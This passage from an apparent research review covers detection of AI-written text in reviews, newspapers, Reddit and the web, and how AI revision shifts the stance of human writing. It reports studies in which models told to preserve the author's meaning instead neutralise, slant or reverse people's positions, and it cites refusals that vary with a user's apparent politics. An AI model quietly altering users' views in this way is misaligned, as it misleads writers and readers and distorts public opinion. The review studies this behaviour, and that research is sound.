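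False positives can't explain these figures. When Emi ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, it graded none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited. Telling heavy editing from full generation is harder. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares EditLens with a rival detector on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens labeled 24 percent as AI-generated and 32 percent as AI-refined, while the rival labeled 5 percent as generated and 61 percent as refined. The detectors roughly agree on how many reviews involved AI (56 and 66 percent), but differ almost fivefold on how many were fully AI-generated. Nobody has the true labels for these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is more accurate.

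The conference lets reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar but treats a fully AI-written review as a possible ethics violation. This distinction also affects how to read a low count. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained its detector on reviews generated entirely by one model. It cautions that its percentages probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, because many reviewers make the scientific judgments themselves and use AI only to polish the text.

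### Newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector flagged about 9 percent of them, labeling 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, meaning that it classified some passages as AI and others as human.

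The team did not correct this figure for detector errors. To check for false positives, they ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. If the specificity is 99.9 percent for all newspaper articles and the sensitivity is, say, 85 percent, the corrected share is 10.6 percent, slightly higher than the published figure.

However, the opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, and local papers print a lot of formulaic text. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the broadcast and radio items its detectors flagged were templates for weather forecasts or subscription ads, which may not involve language models. Weather articles also had the highest AI scores in the newspaper data. Some of those articles certainly did involve AI, since the publisher Advance Publications openly uses it for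 weather reports.

Russell and colleagues found AI text in 9.3 percent of articles from newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent of articles from larger newspapers.

### Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied 51 subreddits, the topical communities on the discussion site Reddit, from 2022 to 2024. It applied the detector Fast-DetectGPT to texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted a text as AI-generated only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99 percent. The length rule alone removed about three-quarters of the comments.

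Under these strict rules, the monthly AI share stayed low nearly everywhere. The highest figure for comments was 8.5 percent, on r/teenagers in February 2023. La Cava and colleagues call teenagers early adopters, but they also report high rates there throughout the period, which began 11 months before ChatGPT's release. Some of the subreddit's AI flags are therefore probably false positives.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses the average detector score, so it needs no threshold. It compares question-and-answer communities with control communities in 2021–22 and 2024–25. The average score of posts in the question-and-answer communities rose by 0.053 points relative to the controls. Posts that the researchers generated with four language models scored between 1.56 and 2.48 points above human posts. Dividing the rise by these gaps gives an increase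 of 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points in the share of AI posts.

That figure measures only how much faster AI text spread in one group of communities than in another. If AI text had spread equally fast in both, the figure would have been zero, however much of it there was.

The same researchers also tested Fast-DetectGPT on AI-written comments, and it gave those from three of the four models almost the same scores as human comments. La Cava and colleagues used this detector too, so their figures probably miss a good deal of AI text, although their longer comments would have been easier to classify.

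### The web

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to correct for detector errors. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web. Common Crawl, an organization that archives public web pages, took the snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Visokay and colleagues ran an open version of Pangram's detector on every page, and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English.

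The pages from before 2022, which supply the false-positive rates, come from 30 of these snapshots. The team had set the Pangram detector to flag 1 percent of human text in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that combined English with another language. An analyst who trusted the 1 percent figure and assumed a sensitivity of 72.5 percent would have estimated that 38 percent of these bilingual pages were AI-modified, even though they predate ChatGPT. When the team ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, it flagged two, which supports treating the earlier flags as errors.

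Sensitivity is harder to measure, because no collection of real web pages comes with reliable AI labels. The team instead used benchmarks, which are sets of texts whose origin is known, and left out any that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including the overlapping benchmarks would have raised the Pangram detector's apparent sensitivity on AI-generated English text from 72.5 to 89.9 percent and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth.

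They then estimated the AI share and the error rates together in one statistical model. The false-positive rate could vary with a site's centrality in the web's network of links and with language, length and domain type. Sensitivity could differ only between pages with and without English. Both rates could shift once after 2021, since newer AI models and newer pages might affect the detectors differently.

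The last step corrects for the makeup of the sample, which includes a disproportionate number of pages from central sites so that there are enough to study. Suppose half of a sample comes from central sites, where 12 percent of pages are AI-modified, and half from peripheral sites, where 28 percent are. The sample average is 20 percent. But if central sites hold only 5 percent of all pages, the correct figure is 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 28, or about 27 percent. Visokay and colleagues weighted every combination of language, length, domain type and centrality in this way, a procedure called poststratification.

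In August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 17.0 percent for pages without English. It was 29.5 percent on .com sites and about 6 percent on .gov and .edu sites. The estimate excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and anything behind a login, so it leaves out most social media.

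The narrow interval probably understates the uncertainty. Binoculars flagged AI and human web pages at about the same rate (its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was close to zero), so the estimate rests largely on one other detector. For non-English pages, that detector's sensitivity was only 36 percent on a benchmark of text from 2023-era models. If it catches half of today's non-English AI text, the share for those pages would be roughly 12 or 13 percent instead of 17.

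### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Source | Texts | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers with AI writing or editing in any part | 89% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | Average AI-writing score per paper | 0.19 |
| Emi | ICLR 2026 reviews | Reviews graded fully AI-generated | 21% |
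| Liang and colleagues | Consumer complaints, August 2024 | Share of text | 17.7% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | New articles, partly or fully AI-generated | 9.1% |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long Reddit comments, 2022–2024 | Comments flagged at a strict threshold, in the highest month and community | 8.5% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | All existing pages, AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |

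These shares measure different things, so they can't be read as a ranking of who uses AI most. For example, a newspaper might publish 100 articles this year, each 20 sentences long, and use a language model to write half of the sentences in 40 of them. The share of articles with any AI text would be 40 percent, the share of AI-written sentences would be 20 percent, and the share of fully AI-generated articles would be zero. If the newspaper's website also held 900 older articles, all written by humans, 4 percent of its pages would contain AI text.

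Dates also affect comparisons between studies. Complaints from August 2024 had a higher AI share than newspaper articles from a year later, but the complaints figure is a share of text and the newspaper figure is a share of articles, so we can't tell which group of writers used AI more. Comparisons within one study are much safer because the unit, date and detector are the same.

### Whether growth has leveled off

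Liang and colleagues reported that growth had slowed sharply by 2024. On Newswire, the share fell slightly, from 24.3 percent in December 2023 to 23.8 percent in September 2024. They suggested that most people inclined to use AI were already doing so, or that newer models' text had become harder to distinguish from human writing. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

The estimate for biomedical abstracts continued to rise, from 31 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025, and was still rising at the end of 2025.

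The trend on the web is less clear. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points per year between February 2023 and January 2025, then by 8.1 points per year. But they also cite an analysis by the company Graphite that found a roughly flat AI share among newly published English-language articles from early 2025 to early 2026.

Both can be right, because one is a share of all existing pages and the other a share of new ones. Suppose a fifth of all web pages are replaced each year. If 25 percent of new pages are AI-modified in each of the first two years, the AI-modified share of all pages rises by 5 percentage points in the first year and 4 in the second. If the share of new pages then jumps to 50 percent and stays there, the share of all pages rises by 8.2 points in the third year and 6.6 in the fourth. The share of all pages grows faster in the last two years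 than in the first two, even though the share of new pages stops rising after the jump.

The 2024 plateau did not last in scientific papers, and the web figures are compatible with it either lasting or ending. It remains unclear whether it lasted in complaints and press releases, because those series end in 2024.

### Opinion writing

Opinion pieces, where stance matters most in a newspaper, contain more AI text than news articles in the same papers. Russell and colleagues compared the two in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 4.56 percent of opinion pieces and 0.71 percent of news articles, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio was about 10 at the *Post* and 1.6 at the *Times*. Even the 4.56 percent for opinion pieces is about half the average for all American newspapers, because these large papers contain little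 AI text overall.

Most authors with a flagged opinion piece were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates of flagged pieces, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 percent. Printing more guest essays would therefore raise a newspaper's AI share, even if no author changed their habits.

Ansari and colleagues studied about 16,800 opinion articles published between 2020 and November 2024 in 25 American, British and Canadian outlets. They counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of such articles rose about tenfold in local papers and 8.6-fold in college papers, with a weaker trend in major papers. These multiples are a poor guide to the actual share, because nearly all the articles flagged before ChatGPT must be false positives. If the detectors wrongly flagged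 0.1 percent of articles in the earlier period, a tenfold rise would bring the flagged share to just 1 percent.

On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found the lowest rates of AI text in discussion communities, and the monthly rate in r/politics never exceeded 1.28 percent. They think people go to these communities to express their own views and have little reason to let a model do it.

In the AI-flagged articles that Ansari and colleagues examined sentence by sentence, the first 40 percent of the text was the most likely to be AI-generated and the last 20 percent the least likely. Perhaps some authors use a model to get started and write the conclusion themselves. In the three national papers, 86.5 percent of the flagged opinion pieces were labeled mixed. That label covers an author who pasted in an AI-written argument as well as one who had a model rephrase two paragraphs, so the counts don't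 measure how often the model supplied the position.

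## Building reference corpora of AI-modified text

The mixture estimator compares a corpus with two reference samples, one human and one AI-modified. Archives from before ChatGPT supply the human sample, but researchers have to make the AI sample themselves, choosing the source texts, task, prompts and models. These choices can change the estimated AI share a lot, as the conflicting figures for computer science abstracts suggest. They matter even more for stance, because a sample can match the vocabulary of AI text well and still misrepresent how a model affects a writer's position.

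### Source texts and tasks

Source texts should date from before ChatGPT, so that no chatbot has already changed them. They should also match the target corpus in genre and topic, because the effect of a revision depends on the original text. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had language models rewrite personal stories. The loss of contractions such as "can't" was about twice as large in transcripts of speech as in Reddit posts, and close to zero in written recollections. Speech transcripts would therefore be a poor starting point for a study of letters to the editor.

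The next choice is what the model does with the source text. Liang and colleagues built their AI sample from peer reviews that GPT-4 had generated in full. But in about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to modify text they provide, according to a United Nations University summary of the usage data. David Deming, one of the researchers who analyzed those data, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the examples of critiquing op-eds and cutting 1,000 words to 800.

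AI editing changes text differently from AI generation. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human documents in dozens of ways and compared the results with about 40,000 fully generated texts. The vocabulary of generated text was two standard deviations more varied than that of human text. Editing barely increased variety and mainly lowered the proportion of content words, which is a poor indicator of whether a text is fully generated. A classifier that used only such style features mistook edited text for human text far more often than for generated text. Estimates based on an AI sample made only of generated text will therefore probably miss many people who use a chatbot as an editor.

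Shan and colleagues also asked the models to change 30, 50 or 70 percent of each text, but measured the actual change afterwards, since a model may not follow such an instruction exactly.

Researchers can test how AI expands notes into full texts by using outlines that a model makes from old texts, like those in the peer-review study. These outlines are adequate for studying vocabulary. But in a stance study, the model might drop an objection while making the outline, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the loss to the expansion, so it is safer to have a person write the notes. A corpus of AI translations requires source texts in another language and people who can judge their stance in that language.

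### Prompts, models and settings

The prompts that researchers invent may not resemble what people type. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) filtered 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations down to 8,700 requests for help with writing about political issues. Annotators then replaced each issue with a blank, removed details specific to it and phrases that leaned for or against it, and kept the rest as typed, including misspellings such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 templates, which the team combined with 212 issues. Many of the templates are requests for an essay, paper, story or script about the issue, so they are better suited to studying generated text than revised text.

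*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) bases its revision prompts on how participants in a writing experiment had used a chatbot. It uses five types of prompt: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar, completing an unfinished essay and expanding one. Both this study and *IssueBench* vary the prompts because a single wording can give an unrepresentative result. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats the way researchers construct prompts as a confounder and reports each model's political lean separately for each method.

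Van Nuenen's study shows how much the wording of a revision prompt can matter. Three models rewrote 300 stories, averaging 244 words each, under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." Another was a request to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third was only "Please rewrite the following story."

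Van Nuenen measured the change in 13 features of style, such as word length, commas and first-person pronouns. The table gives the average size of the change in standard deviations, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

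Asking the models to "rewrite" the stories rather than "improve" them made little difference. The average change across models was 1.16 standard deviations with "rewrite" and 1.11 with "improve", and each of the 13 features moved in the same direction under both prompts. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, to 0.76. But the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Gemini changed the stories more when asked to preserve the voice than GPT-5.4 did when asked to improve them.

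The voice-preserving prompt also worked unevenly. It cut the change in emotional words by about 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If the same is true of arguments, asking a chatbot to "keep my opinion" might keep it from adding praise for the toll but not from deleting an objection. The study didn't test this, because it measured style rather than positions on an issue.

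Van Nuenen measured how similar in meaning the rewrites were to the originals by comparing numerical summaries of the texts. Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90 across the models, against 0.22 for random pairs of stories, and van Nuenen concludes that the rewriting mainly affected form. These scores are weak evidence that rewriting would preserve stance, since a letter changed only from "I oppose the toll" to "I support the toll" would probably score high too.

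Sampling settings seem to matter less. The main one is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When van Nuenen had 50 stories rewritten at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, the pattern of changes was almost identical. A single output can still be unusual, so it is worth collecting several per text. *IssueBench* collected five for each prompt.

Length needs more care because longer texts are more likely to contain any given word. Suppose a word appears in 5 percent of sentences in both human and AI text. A letter of ten sentences has a 40 percent chance of containing it, and a letter of twenty sentences has a 64 percent chance. If the AI letters are twice as long as the human ones, the word will look like a sign of AI use to an analyst who counts whole letters. Analysts can avoid this by matching lengths or by counting sentences instead of letters.

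### Prompted text, paired revisions and logged drafts

The simplest way to study stance is to have a model write about an issue from a prompt alone. *IssueBench* does this with neutral requests that name an issue but no position. On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses took the same stance. This measures the model's default stance, the position it takes when the user doesn't specify one. It matters for letters whose authors leave the position to the chatbot.

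The opinions a model expresses in its own statements are a poor guide to how it changes the stance of text people have written. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told models to improve human posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The correlation between the resulting shift in stance and the opinion the same model expressed when asked for its own statement was only 0.41, so differences in the models' own statements account for about 17 percent of the variation in how they shifted people's posts. On atheism, the models' own statements were favorable, but the models tended to make people's posts less favorable.

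In the toll example, suppose that unassisted letters would be 40 percent for the toll, 20 percent neutral and 40 percent against, and that 30 percent of authors use a chatbot. When asked for a letter about the toll with no position given, the chatbot writes letters that are 70 percent for, 20 percent neutral and 10 percent against. An analyst who assumed the AI-modified letters followed this distribution would predict that published letters would be 49 percent for, 20 percent neutral and 31 percent against. But suppose that everyone who uses the chatbot asks it to polish a finished letter, and that it changes only a tenth of their opposing letters, making them neutral. Published letters would then be 40 percent for, 21.2 percent neutral and 38.8 percent against, so support would not change, whereas the analyst predicted a nine-point rise.

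To find that a tenth of objections became neutral, researchers need each original letter paired with its revision. If a chatbot turned ten supporting letters into opposing ones and ten opposing letters into supporting ones, the totals would stay the same, so the revised letters alone would not reveal the changes. Pairs show how often each starting stance becomes each final stance, and these frequencies are the entries of a stance transition matrix.

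Tsirtsis and colleagues used paired posts, but their main analysis leaves out parts of the transition matrix. It includes no neutral originals, and it drops revisions that switched sides because users would be unlikely to publish them. The findings were similar with those revisions included, but a transition matrix needs to count them.

Researchers usually pair original and AI-modified texts by running old texts through a model, which assumes that authors would accept all of the model's changes. Logs of real people writing with AI can be used to test that assumption. An early example is *CoAuthor* (2022), which recorded people writing stories and essays with GPT-3. Writers pressed a key to get five suggestions, and the system logged whether they accepted or dismissed them. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that the data include 615 argumentative essays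 and that writers accepted 72.3 percent of the suggestions. But the logs don't include a version of each essay written without AI, and they don't cover people who paste in a complete AI draft and edit it lightly. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found no public dataset covering this behavior and had to simulate it.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closer to a complete record in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposition. A model then received the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. The writers could edit this version to reflect their opinion, then chose between it and their own paragraph. They edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs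 and preferred their own in 15.7 percent of cases.

The two versions differed much more when the model was not given the full paragraph. Separate readers rated both versions on 20 scales from 0 to 100, such as how confident or extreme the writer seemed. The average gap was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. With the full paragraph, the gap was 6.0 points if the prompt asked for an improvement and 4.8 if it asked for a rewrite.

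Every participant in the experiment first wrote without AI, so each has an unassisted version for comparison. This avoids a selection problem in the writing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. There, 12 of the 55 people with access to a chatbot refused to let it generate their essay, so differences between heavy users and people without access partly reflect who chose to rely on the chatbot. But someone who has just written a full paragraph has thought the issue through, and may notice changes that a person who typed one line would miss.

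### Additional requirements for measuring stance

A stance corpus needs plenty of texts for every starting stance, even those that are rare in the archive, while a vocabulary sample can keep the archive's mix of opinions. Suppose a model turns 10 percent of opposing letters neutral. With 20 opposing letters, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the estimate would be nearly useless. With 200 letters, it is about 4 points.

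The corpus should also cover both more and less controversial topics, unless it is meant for only one policy. A model might soften letters about abortion even if it leaves letters about potholes unchanged. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote against domestic violence, stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion and wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language.

People should label the stance of each text without knowing whether it is the original or the AI revision. Otherwise, a reader who expects chatbots to hedge may find hedging in every AI version. Each reader should also see only one version of a text, since comparing the two would reveal which is the original. The labels need to distinguish texts that give only one side from texts that mostly favor a side but mention the other, as the five labels in *IssueBench* do. With only three labels, a chatbot could add a counterargument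 to every text without changing the results.

Comparing a model's edits with human copy-edits shows how much of the change comes from revision in general. If a human editor turns 3 of 100 opposing letters neutral and a model turns 10, only the additional 7 are specific to the model. The comparison also accounts for inconsistent labeling, which makes some letters seem to change stance when they haven't.

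Public collections offer only partial substitutes. According to *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), those with labeled edits come mainly from Wikipedia, academic writing and student essays. One of them, IteraTeR, contains 172,692 human edits, each labeled by whether it changes the meaning (*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *MixDetect* and Abdulhai and colleagues both use the first and second drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars as a human control. But those students revised in response to expert feedback on their arguments, so some may have changed their essay's position more than a copy editor would.

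The corpus should also record refusals, which are often rare. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, counted 1,301 among 146,350 outputs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested political requests and found refusal rates from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 10 percent for Grok 4.3. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that Llama models refused most often on topics such as Gaza and abortion, and refused the same question more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. Dropping refusals could therefore remove more letters from one side than from the other.

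Revisions that writers reject matter for a similar reason. If a model makes 20 of 100 objections neutral, but in 12 of those cases the writers send their own version instead, the model changes 8 published letters rather than 20.

### How a reference corpus ages

A corpus built with one model can misrepresent text written with its successors. Models differ in vocabulary, as the decline of "delve" showed, and in how they edit. Of the three editing models that Shan and colleagues tested, two made word use more predictable and one made it less predictable. Models also differ in habits that affect the stance a text expresses. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports that, when asked to argue one side of an issue, DeepSeek V4 Pro added unrequested caveats or opposing views in 27 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 42 percent.

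Models from the same period can also be very similar. In the experiment with British writers, the average distortion was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. If models were as similar in how they changed the stance of letters, the mix of models would hardly matter, but an analyst would need to check.

Liang and colleagues advise choosing the model that people most likely used when they wrote the target corpus. This was easier in 2023, when ChatGPT dominated the market. The current mix of models is unknown, so the safest approach is to report results for each model separately. If one model turns 4 percent of objections neutral and another turns 12 percent, any mix of the two must fall between those figures, though a mix that includes a third, untested model might not. Researchers should also keep the originals and prompts so they can run them through each new model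 and compare the results.

### A specification for letters about a road toll

A corpus for the toll letters could start with 600 letters about road tolls written before ChatGPT's release, each 100 to 300 words long. Readers would sort candidate letters by stance until they had 200 for the toll, 200 neutral and 200 against. Neutral letters will probably be the hardest to find, so the researchers may need to include letters from other towns with similar tolls.

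Three current models would then revise every letter in three ways: correcting its grammar, polishing it, and expanding notes that a person had made from it. For each task, the researchers would take five wordings from real requests and assign one at random to each letter. Human editors would do the same three tasks.

| Part of the corpus | Cells | Texts per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 3 stances | 200 | 600 |
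| AI revisions | 3 stances × 3 tasks × 3 models | 200 | 5,400 |
| Human revisions | 3 stances × 3 tasks | 200 | 1,800 |
| Letters from a prompt with no position | 3 models | 200 | 600 |
| Logged writers | 3 stances × 3 versions | 100 | 900 |

The logged part would involve 300 new participants, 100 for each stance. Each would write a letter without AI, receive a revision from a randomly chosen model and decide what to send, which would give three versions per person. Within each stance, a rejection rate of about 16 percent would have a margin of error of 7 points.

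Three readers would label each of the 9,300 texts on a five-point scale without knowing its origin, for a total of 27,900 readings. That number is feasible because the experiment with British writers collected about ten readings for each of 10,008 paragraphs. If a model refused to revise a letter, the researchers would record the refusal and count the letter as sent unchanged.

With 200 letters per stance, the corpus could detect a model that turns 10 percent of objections neutral when human editors turn 3 percent. The margin of error on that 7-point difference would be about 5 points, so the corpus could not reliably detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. Pooling the three models' revisions would help less than tripling the number of letters, because all three models revise the same 200. Halving the margin would take about 800 letters per stance.

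Finally, the researchers would set aside 50 of the 200 letters for each stance, along with all their revisions, to test any estimator they build from the rest. Splitting the versions of a letter between the two groups would make the test too easy, because the estimator would be tested on nearly the same text it was built from.

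## How AI revision changes the stance of a text

In experiments on AI writing help, some texts became more neutral, some moved toward one particular side of the issue whatever their authors thought, and in some the author's own view was expressed more strongly. The experiments gave the models different tasks and measured different things, so these findings may not conflict.

### Essays about money and happiness

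Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look up arguments or get comments on a draft, and said it had written less than 40 percent of their text. The other 27 relied on it more heavily.

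GPT-4o labeled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative difference, so the shares could be 34 and 20 percent, or 84 and 50 percent. The paper gives two p-values for it, 0.017 and "< 0.036". The first matches the reported test statistic, and both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy matters little.

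The self-selection mentioned earlier is a bigger problem. People with no firm view may be more likely both to let a chatbot write their essay and to write a neutral essay without one. Suppose 40 percent of people in each group would write a neutral essay with or without AI, which is 18 of the 45 people without access and 22 of the 55 with it. If 18 of those 22 become heavy users, then 18 of the 27 heavy users (67 percent) write neutral essays, against 40 percent of the people without AI. Going from 40 to 67 percent is a relative increase of 67 percent, almost the same as the real result, even though the chatbot has changed nobody's position.

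Comparing all 55 people with all 45 would avoid this problem, because both groups in the example are 40 percent neutral. The paper's test instead compares only the heavy users with the group that had no AI.

The chat logs make it plausible that the effect is real. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the chatbot began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended with a list of other things that affect well-being. This participant borrowed only some of its arguments and still wrote that money can "certainly" lead to happiness. Someone who pasted in the whole answer would have submitted a neutral essay. The heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

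### Revisions of 86 student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in their second experiment, which used the 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised every first draft under each of the five types of instruction, and the team compared these revisions with the students' own second drafts.

To measure how revision changed the essays, researchers converted each one into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the points a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essay.

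The paper concludes that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but in its main analysis each model also received an expert's comments on the draft's claims, evidence and reasoning. When the team left the comments out, the average shift from grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. About two-thirds of the shift therefore came from the comments, and a model that acts on such comments will change more than the grammar.

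The "minimal edits" label is also misleading, because its prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." On a second version of the measure, again without comments, Gemini moved essays by 0.347 and GPT-5 mini by 0.240 with this prompt, compared with only 0.039 and 0.051 with the grammar prompt. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting changes an essay a lot, but weak evidence that proofreading does.

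It is also weaker evidence about stance than about style. The points could move in a common direction just because the prose became more formal, and the models' general revisions did cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revisions tended to favor self-driving cars, but they give examples, not a count of the essays that changed sides.

The examples show different changes. One student listed arguments on both sides before concluding that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but made the essay more one-sided by reducing the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect. Another student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude, asked to revise for grammar, deleted "perhaps" but added that this was true only until the country could put the cars to good use. In a third essay, Gemini expanded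 a neutral introduction by saying that the cars have "a complex dual potential".

### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

To look for similar differences outside the laboratory, the team compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper had one review that Pangram's detector classified as fully human and one it classified as fully AI-generated, so differences between the papers can't explain differences between the two sets of reviews.

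According to the paper's abstract, scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher than in the human ones. But the averages in its results section are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of only 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The reviews differed more in what they praised and criticized. GPT-4o picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows the published figures as shares of reviews.

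| Point raised | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Narrow results that may not generalize, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Poor scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

These are differences in priorities, so they come closer to a shift in expressed values than the scores do. Some of the relative differences are large (AI reviews were 136 percent more likely to praise reproducibility), but few reviews of either kind raise those points. As with the essays, the reviewers chose whether to use AI. A reviewer in a hurry might skip comments on the writing and give a slightly kinder score even without a chatbot.

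### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the author's choice by running existing texts through nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They asked the models to improve tweets about six topics, such as feminism and atheism, and to draft posts from single-sentence arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and the death penalty. They instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

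The team scored the stance of every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Five classifiers compared the text with the average "in favor" text and the average "against" text on the same topic, and each produced a confidence score that the text was in favor. The text's score is the average of these five, with more weight on the more accurate classifiers. The bias is the revision's score minus the original's. For example, one tweet joked that wanting to improve the world "makes me ugly", ended with a feminist hashtag, and scored 0.704. In Llama's revision, the author was "unapologetically beautiful" and the score was 0.965, so the bias was 0.261.

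A higher score means the classifiers are more certain which side a text is on, but the text may not express a stronger opinion. For example, replacing a joke with a plain statement can raise the score even if the author's view stays the same.

When Gemma 3 12B improved the tweets, its changes were biased, on average, against atheism and in favor of the five other topics. These included both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so a simple left-wing or right-wing slant can't explain the results. Part of the explanation may be that polishing makes a post sound more positive about whatever it discusses. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, including a shift toward gun control in drafted posts, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias.

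The main analysis leaves out reversals, where the classifiers assign a revision the opposite stance from the original. The appendix reports how often this happens, and the rates are sometimes very high.

| Original text | Classified on the opposite side after Gemma 3 12B | After GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets against feminism | 60.8% | 18.8% |
| Tweets for feminism | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Tweets against acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 14.9% |
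| Tweets for atheism | 19.3% | 1.5% |
| Tweets against Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Arguments against gun control | 31.6% | 20.8% |
| Arguments for the death penalty | 21.8% | 11.2% |

Some AI revisions clearly reverse a text's stance. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". Another tweet called climate change a hoax and said sarcastically that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING". Ministral rewrote it as a sincere warning about the climate.

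Others are probably classification errors. The classifiers mislabeled about 18 percent of the human tweets about feminism. The team used only originals that the classifiers had labeled correctly, but had no human labels for the revisions. Errors could therefore account for much of GPT-5.6 Luna's 18.8 percent. They could account for most of Gemma's 60.8 percent only if the classifiers mislabeled polished posts far more often than ordinary tweets.

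The effect of reversals depends on how carefully people read the revision before publishing it. In the toll example, suppose 120 of the 400 letters against the toll are revised by a chatbot. If it reversed them at Gemma's rate for feminism and every author sent the result, 73 letters would switch sides, and the published letters would be 47.3 percent for the toll and 32.7 percent against, instead of 40 percent each. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rate, 23 would switch. No letters would switch if every author noticed the reversal and sent the original instead.

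A model's stated opinions predict these shifts only loosely, but its instructions can change them. Gemma's bias in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the political viewpoint added to its instructions became more conservative.

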